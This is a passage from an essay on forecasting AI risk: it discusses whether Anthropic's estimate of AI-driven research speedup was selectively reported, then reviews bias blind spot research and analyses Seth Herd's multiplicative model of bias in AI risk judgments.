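Anthropic supplied nearly all the data in this dispute. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Investors might welcome signs of fast progress but regulators might not, so it isn't obvious which answer would suit Anthropic better. METR takes donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. It also employs Cunningham and supported his paper. METR was therefore behind both the calculation that AI's progress wasn't yet feeding itself and the finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

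METR seems to have treated evidence from surveys consistently. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because of the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. In November, METR reported what staff said about their productivity, but based its estimate of 1.9 on test scores. Basing the estimate on informal polls would have been a double standard.

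Anthropic's own statements raise more doubt. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use that July was low, but thought those models might already have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

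The public report left out an uncertainty that would have mattered to readers. This is evidence of selective reporting but not of biased reasoning, since the private version discussed both possibilities. It would be a double standard if Anthropic treated 1.97 as clearly below 2 but dismissed 2.03 as too uncertain to count as above 2.

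## Believing oneself unbiased, and overconfidence about AI risk

People recognise bias in others more readily than in themselves. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot and measure it by asking people how prone they and others are to various biases. It is a worry for judgments about AI risk because someone who thinks she has judged the evidence objectively may see little reason to doubt her conclusion. The blind spot shows up reliably in questionnaires, but there is less evidence that it harms people's judgment, and applying it to AI forecasts takes a good deal of guesswork.

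### Rating oneself and other people

Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross first demonstrated the effect in 2002. They described eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming circumstances for failure, and three ordinary shortcomings: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and underestimating how long a job will take. Participants rated how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On average, they rated themselves as less biased but about equally prone to the shortcomings.

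In another experiment, participants compared themselves with other people on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and tended to rate themselves favorably. Pronin and her colleagues then told them that people usually do this, and asked how accurate their own ratings were. A large majority of those who had rated themselves better than average said their ratings were accurate or too modest.

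The original samples had only 24 to 91 people. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated the work with 969 people in three samples and filed their plans before collecting data. The table shows how much lower people rated themselves than others on a nine-point scale.

| Sample | People | Gap for biases | Gap for shortcomings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong undergraduates | 45 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Americans online, first sample | 303 | 1.15 | 0.52 |
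| Americans online, second sample | 621 | 1.80 | 0.73 |

Across the three samples, the gap was 1.00 standard deviations for biases, which is large, and 0.34 for shortcomings. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the result as mixed, apparently because of the gap for shortcomings. Pronin and her colleagues had found no reliable gap for shortcomings, and thought this was because people can see their own procrastination but not their own bias. Their study probably had too few participants to detect one. People may rate themselves as less biased partly because they rate themselves favourably on most things, but the gap was clearly larger for biases than for shortcomings.

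When Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment on traits, about four in five people denied that they had overrated themselves. Some of them were probably right, since some people are more dependable than average. Ratings like these can show that a group as a whole overrates itself, but not which members do.

### Looking for bias and not finding it

Pronin and Kugler (2007) argued that the blind spot arises partly because people judge others mainly by their behaviour, but judge themselves partly by examining their own thoughts and intentions. Introspection is a poor way to detect biases that people aren't aware of. Suppose a researcher at an AI company wonders whether her salary has made her too relaxed about the risks. She remembers reading the arguments carefully and wanting to get the answer right. She can't remember deciding to believe what suited her employer, so she concludes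 that her salary made no difference.

But she would probably remember the same things if the salary had influenced her. Suppose she has a 95% chance of finding no sign of bias if she is biased, and a 99% chance if she isn't. If she initially thought there was a 50% chance she was biased, finding no sign of it should lower her estimate only to 49%. A researcher at a charity that campaigns about AI risk, whose job depends on the danger being serious, would learn just as little from looking for bias in herself.

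Doctors seem to make this mistake about gifts from drug companies. Dana and Loewenstein reported in 2003 that doctors thought the gifts strongly affected their colleagues' judgment but not their own.

The other main explanation is naive realism, the assumption that one sees things as they are, so that those who disagree must be uninformed or biased. Someone who holds this assumption first tries to explain the facts to her opponent. If he already knows them and still disagrees, she concludes that something is distorting his judgment. She doesn't consider that she may have misread the evidence, or that he may have started from a different but reasonable prior.

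A researcher who fears an AI catastrophe may decide that a well-informed colleague dismisses the danger to protect his career, while the colleague may decide that she exaggerates it because she likes to think of herself as farsighted. Each treats the disagreement as evidence of the other's bias, but it is equally good evidence of their own.

### Repeating what the experimenter said

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, suggested a more mundane explanation. In a typical study, participants read that psychologists have found a certain bias in people, and then rate how strongly the average person shows it. They give a high rating because they have just read that people have the bias. They have read nothing about themselves in particular, so they feel freer to rate themselves lower.

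Mandel and his colleagues tested this in two experiments with 1,057 people and 18 biases. People again rated themselves as less biased than the average respondent, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. As they had predicted, self-ratings varied more between participants than ratings of others did. In the first experiment, 74% of participants gave other people an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, and 50% gave themselves an average rating above it. In the second, the figures were 78% and 62%.

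This evidence is weaker than it looks, because other explanations predict the same results. If people underestimate their own bias for any reason, fewer of them will rate themselves above the midpoint. Self-ratings should also vary more than ratings of the average respondent, since participants differ from one another but are all judging the same average. A better test would be to describe a bias without saying that people have it, and check whether the gap shrinks.

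One of the descriptions gives the theory some support. Participants read that "many psychological studies have shown" that people respond to counterevidence by strengthening their beliefs. This is the backfire effect, which later studies mostly failed to find. Participants rated the average respondent 4.80 for this tendency and themselves 4.16. If most people don't react this way, participants were probably more wrong about others than about themselves, and they made that mistake because they believed what the researchers told them.

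Mandel and colleagues also point out that Pronin, Lin and Ross had asked some people to rate one of their parents. These people generally thought their parent was no more biased than they were themselves. The theory about introspection doesn't easily explain this, because people can't look inside a parent's mind any more than they can look inside a stranger's. They may have rated their parent this way out of affection, or because they knew the parent well enough to set aside a general claim about what people do.

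Mandel and his colleagues asked people how they had made their ratings and found only weak support for that theory. People said they relied more on how people generally behave than on introspection, even when judging themselves, although the difference was larger when they judged others. Their reliance on introspection explained only about 1% of the variation in the blind spot. But these answers are self-reports, and people may not be able to observe their own thinking very accurately.

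### Clever people and the blind spot

Intelligence does not seem to help people see their own biases. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) tested this with well-known errors of reasoning, such as judging a decision by how it turned out. People who scored higher on several measures of ability and thinking style had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots. Those without a blind spot were no less biased on the reasoning tasks.

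The New Yorker covered the study in an article by Jonah Lehrer called "Why smart people are stupid", and many readers took away the idea that clever people are more biased in general. In *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called VincentYu pointed out that the paper says twice that most cognitive biases are weaker in people of higher ability. The blind spot was an exception to that pattern. (Myside bias, as the gun control studies suggest, is roughly unrelated to ability.)

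Mandel and colleagues found a small correlation of 0.20 between ability and the blind spot in both of their experiments. Their second experiment also tested six biases directly. People with higher ability were less prone to three of them: judging a decision by its outcome, accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is true, and letting an arbitrary number influence an estimate. Ability made no reliable difference to the other three.

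The data also don't support the idea that clever people have larger blind spots because they really are less biased, and know it. The size of someone's blind spot for a particular bias was mostly unrelated to how strongly she showed that bias. The only exception was the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone's looks or manner spreads to their other qualities. The relationship with ability also had a different source in each experiment. In the first, more able people rated themselves as less biased, and in the second, they rated others as more biased. This inconsistency makes the effect hard to interpret, and the effect is far too small to tell us much about a particular clever person.

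### Whether feeling objective does harm

Feeling objective may make people more likely to act on their biases. In a simulated hiring task, Uhlmann and Cohen (2007) asked some people about their own objectivity just before they chose between job candidates. These people discriminated more by gender, mainly if they already believed gender stereotypes or if the researchers had subtly brought stereotypes to mind. Uhlmann and Cohen's explanation was that people who feel objective treat whatever comes to mind as true, and therefore as a good reason to act.

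This experiment is the most direct evidence that feeling objective can make judgment worse, because the researchers induced the feeling. But a simulated hiring decision is very different from a forecast about AI, and several other well-known effects of subtle reminders have failed to replicate. The result would be much more convincing if a large independent study had confirmed it.

Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) developed a questionnaire that measures the size of a person's bias blind spot. People with larger blind spots gave less weight to other people's advice. They also benefited less from training meant to reduce a different bias, the habit of explaining people's behavior by their character rather than their circumstances.

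Better judgment probably doesn't explain the result. A person can reasonably ignore advice if her judgment is better than her adviser's, but scores on the questionnaire had little to do with intelligence or skill at making decisions. The correlation still doesn't show that the blind spot caused people to ignore advice. Some people may simply be stubborn, and dislike both taking advice and admitting faults.

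If the blind spot has this effect, it would matter more in a dispute about AI than in most laboratory tasks, because a forecaster who can't check her answer for decades depends heavily on other people to point out her mistakes.

### What training can change

Telling people to be fair did little in the death penalty experiments, but more thorough training seems to help. Morewedge and colleagues (2015) taught people about several biases, including the blind spot and confirmation bias, through either a computer game or a video. The game, which included practice and personal feedback, reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by roughly 19% or more at both times.

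These are impressive results for a single session. In a later field study, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave business students similar training and found that they were less likely to choose a tempting but inferior answer to a case about a risky decision. The students did the case as ordinary coursework and didn't know it was connected to the training, so they weren't just trying to please the researchers.

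A lower blind spot score isn't worth much in itself, though, because people can lower it by rating themselves as more biased, or others as less biased, without changing how they judge evidence. Mandel and colleagues question whether training to reduce the blind spot is needed, since the ratings may mostly reflect how researchers describe the biases. The improvements in confirmation bias and in the business case are better evidence of a useful change.

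Even in those tasks, the researchers knew in advance which answers were better. Training that helps a student avoid a trap in a business case may not help someone decide how much weight to give an argument about AI that she finds frightening or absurd.

### Eight small biases multiplied

*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, by Seth Herd, is the most detailed attempt to apply this research to AI. Herd worked on a US intelligence programme about bias from 2011 to 2014 and began studying AI alignment in 2022. He argues that biases which look modest in experiments can compound when people think about a complicated question. A small bias in the same direction at each stage, from framing the question to remembering the evidence, could produce a large error.

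He thinks people are especially prone to overconfidence about AI risk because they get so little feedback. He cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts develop reliable intuition only if their field has stable patterns and gives them plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions, but long-range political forecasting doesn't. Questions about AI also cross so many fields that nobody is an expert in all of them, and people tend to underestimate the importance of what they don't know.

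Herd estimates the total effect by giving each stage a number by which bias multiplies the odds of the favoured conclusion. He counts each stage twice, once for a person's own bias and once for the bias of the people she trusts (the "social" bias). The two numbers differ only for selecting evidence, so the table gives the others once. The last column shows how confident she would be in the favoured conclusion if an unbiased reading of the evidence supported a probability of 50%.

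| Type of thinker | Framing | Selecting (own) | Selecting (social) | Evaluating | Remembering | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 58% |
| Careful about choosing evidence | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 69% |
| Typical | 1.25 | 1.9 | 2 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 86% |
| In an echo chamber | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 97% |

The second row is his caricature of an average scientist, who makes sure to look at all the evidence but is attached to her own way of framing the question. Her own biases multiply to

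1.25 × 1.1 × 1.12 × 1.1 = 1.69

The social biases have the same values, so the total is 1.69 × 1.69, or about 2.87. Herd then reduces this because biases don't always push in the same direction. The formula that reproduces his table keeps 70% of the amount above 1:

1 + 0.7 × (2.87 − 1) = 2.31

Odds of 1 to 1 therefore become 2.31 to 1, which is a probability of 70%. (The table has 69% because it drops the decimals instead of rounding. The essay also describes the adjustment as multiplying the total by 0.7, which would give 67%.)

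### How much of the estimate rests on data

Herd calls his numbers very rough and invites readers to substitute their own. The number for evaluating evidence has the best support, because many experiments have found that people rate welcome evidence more highly. He puts the typical difference at about 12%, which gives a multiplier of 1.12.

A difference in ratings can't be converted into a change in odds this way, because the percentage depends on how the researchers numbered the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a rise from 3.5 to 4 is an increase of 14%. If the researchers had numbered the same scale from 0 to 6, the same answers would be 2.5 and 3, an increase of 20%. The multiplier would change from 1.14 to 1.2 even though people's beliefs were the same.

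The effect of a bias on someone's beliefs also depends on how much evidence she reads. Suppose she reads one argument for a claim and one against it, each of which should change the odds by a factor of 3. An unbiased reader would end up where she started. If she gives the welcome argument 12% too much weight, measured on a logarithmic scale so that weights add up, her odds rise by a factor of 3 to the power of 0.12, or 1.14. That is close to Herd's figure. But after ten such pairs the factor would be 3.7, enough to raise her confidence from 50% to 79%. The same bias could therefore distort her beliefs much more than he assumes, or less if most arguments are weak.

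The 1.9 multiplier for selecting evidence has a similar problem, because it comes from the pooled studies of what people choose to read, and those studies didn't measure belief.

Herd acknowledges that no data support the framing values. Removing them for the average scientist lowers her final confidence from 70% to 61%. The social values are also mostly guesses, based on the idea that other people's biases are about as large as one's own. Removing those too lowers her confidence to 56%. For the typical thinker, the same two changes reduce confidence from 87% to 66%, and most of what remains comes from the doubtful multiplier for selection.

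The adjustment for biases that push in different directions is also crude. A correlation of 0.7 shows how closely two biases tend to go together, not how much of their combined effect survives. If 30% of the effect did cancel out, removing it on a logarithmic scale would make more sense, because the biases multiply. That would give 68% for the average scientist and 95% for someone in an echo chamber, close to the table's 69% and 97%, so the choice of method matters less than the guesses.

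Multiplying the stages may also count some bias twice, because a person who reads mostly welcome articles has fewer unwelcome ones to misjudge or forget. But Herd leaves out the double-counting of opinions that people pick up from one another, which he thinks may have a large effect.

His general argument doesn't depend on any one of these figures. Biases at different stages probably add up to some extent, and they are unlikely to cancel out exactly. But the table doesn't show whether a careful researcher whose estimate would be 50% without bias is now at 52% or 80%.

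### The alarmed and the dismissive

The same calculation works in either direction. Where an unbiased reading of the evidence would support a 50% chance of catastrophe, Herd's average scientist would end up at about 70% if she leaned towards alarm and about 30% if she leaned towards dismissal. He thinks both sides have motives. Some people want to look forward to a bright future, while others are proud of being willing to face doom. People on either side may be attached to a theory or want the respect of friends who share it.

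We can use his numbers to estimate how much of the dispute between the AI forecasters could be due to bias. At the end of the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The sceptics' median was 0.12%, or odds of about 1 to 832. The concerned group's odds were therefore about 208 times as high.

If both groups had read the same evidence with equal and opposite biases, each would need to have shifted its odds by a factor of about 14, because 14 × 14 is roughly 200. That is far more than Herd's figure of 2.3 for a careful scientist and more than his 6.6 for a typical thinker, but less than his 45 for someone in an echo chamber. Two careful scientists with opposite biases would differ by a factor of only about 5.

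So either the forecasters were much more biased than he thinks careful people are, or most of their disagreement came from something else, plausibly their different starting points, such as the slow spread of technology and the extinction of large mammals. The calculation doesn't suggest that the truth is halfway between the groups, since one side may have been more biased than the other, or neither may have been very biased.

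Bias can also make people less confident than they should be. Suppose the evidence supports a 90% chance that some AI policy will fail, but a researcher likes the policy. Her bias might lower her estimate to 80%. Herd concludes that "everyone's confidence is probably too high, on most things, most of the time", but his table can't establish this because it starts everyone at 50%, where any bias looks like overconfidence.

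The claim that believing oneself unbiased makes people overconfident about AI risk is, for now, an extrapolation from other people and other tasks. The studies described above tested students and online participants, and Herd cites no study that measured the bias blind spot among AI forecasters. For the claim to hold, AI forecasters would have to think they are less biased than other people, and those who think so most strongly would have to be more overconfident.

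Researchers could test it fairly easily by asking forecasters on both sides to rate their own biases and their opponents', without first telling them that people are biased. They could then compare the answers with the forecasters' accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two. This would show whether forecasters who claim to be objective are worse calibrated, meaning that events they call 90% likely happen less than 90% of the time, but it wouldn't show who is right about catastrophe.

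### When knowing about bias makes things worse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects disaster from AI by default, warned in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007) that people who learn about biases may only get better at dismissing arguments they dislike. He recalled telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% sure, they are right only about 70% of the time. He hurriedly added that she should apply this to herself as well, but she replied that it was great and she would use it all the time.

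The charge of bias is useful in an argument because it fits anyone. A dismissive reader can say that people who warn about AI want attention or donations, and an alarmed reader can say that people who build it want to get rich. Both may be right about the motives, but a person with a motive can still have a good argument. Yudkowsky's warning applies to his own side as much as to the other, so someone who uses it only to explain why other people ignore the danger has made the mistake he describes.

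Lowering every estimate in response would also be a mistake. A commenter on Herd's essay objected that people are sometimes right to be confident even when well-meaning experts disagree, because they understand the other side's arguments and can see what is wrong with them. Herd agreed that this happens, especially on narrow questions, but thinks it happens far less often than people believe. The commenter accepted that such cases are rare and that anyone who thinks they are in one should be suspicious, though not "infinitely suspicious".

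I think the reader is right that the suspicion needs a limit. If a forecaster could never trust her own judgment of arguments, she would have no reason to trust the argument that she is biased. Two other readers said that calibration exercises had shown them to be underconfident, so telling them to doubt themselves more would have made their estimates worse. Herd warns that his essay could have this effect on people who are already too modest.

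He suggests that people give a range instead of a single number, and separate what they think from what they would conclude after allowing for other people's opinions. A researcher might write that she puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% on her own reading of the arguments, but at 15% to 30% once she takes account of equally informed people who disagree. This won't remove her bias, but readers can see how far she has moved towards those people and avoid counting their opinions twice. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% can do the same, and may have to move just as far in the other direction.
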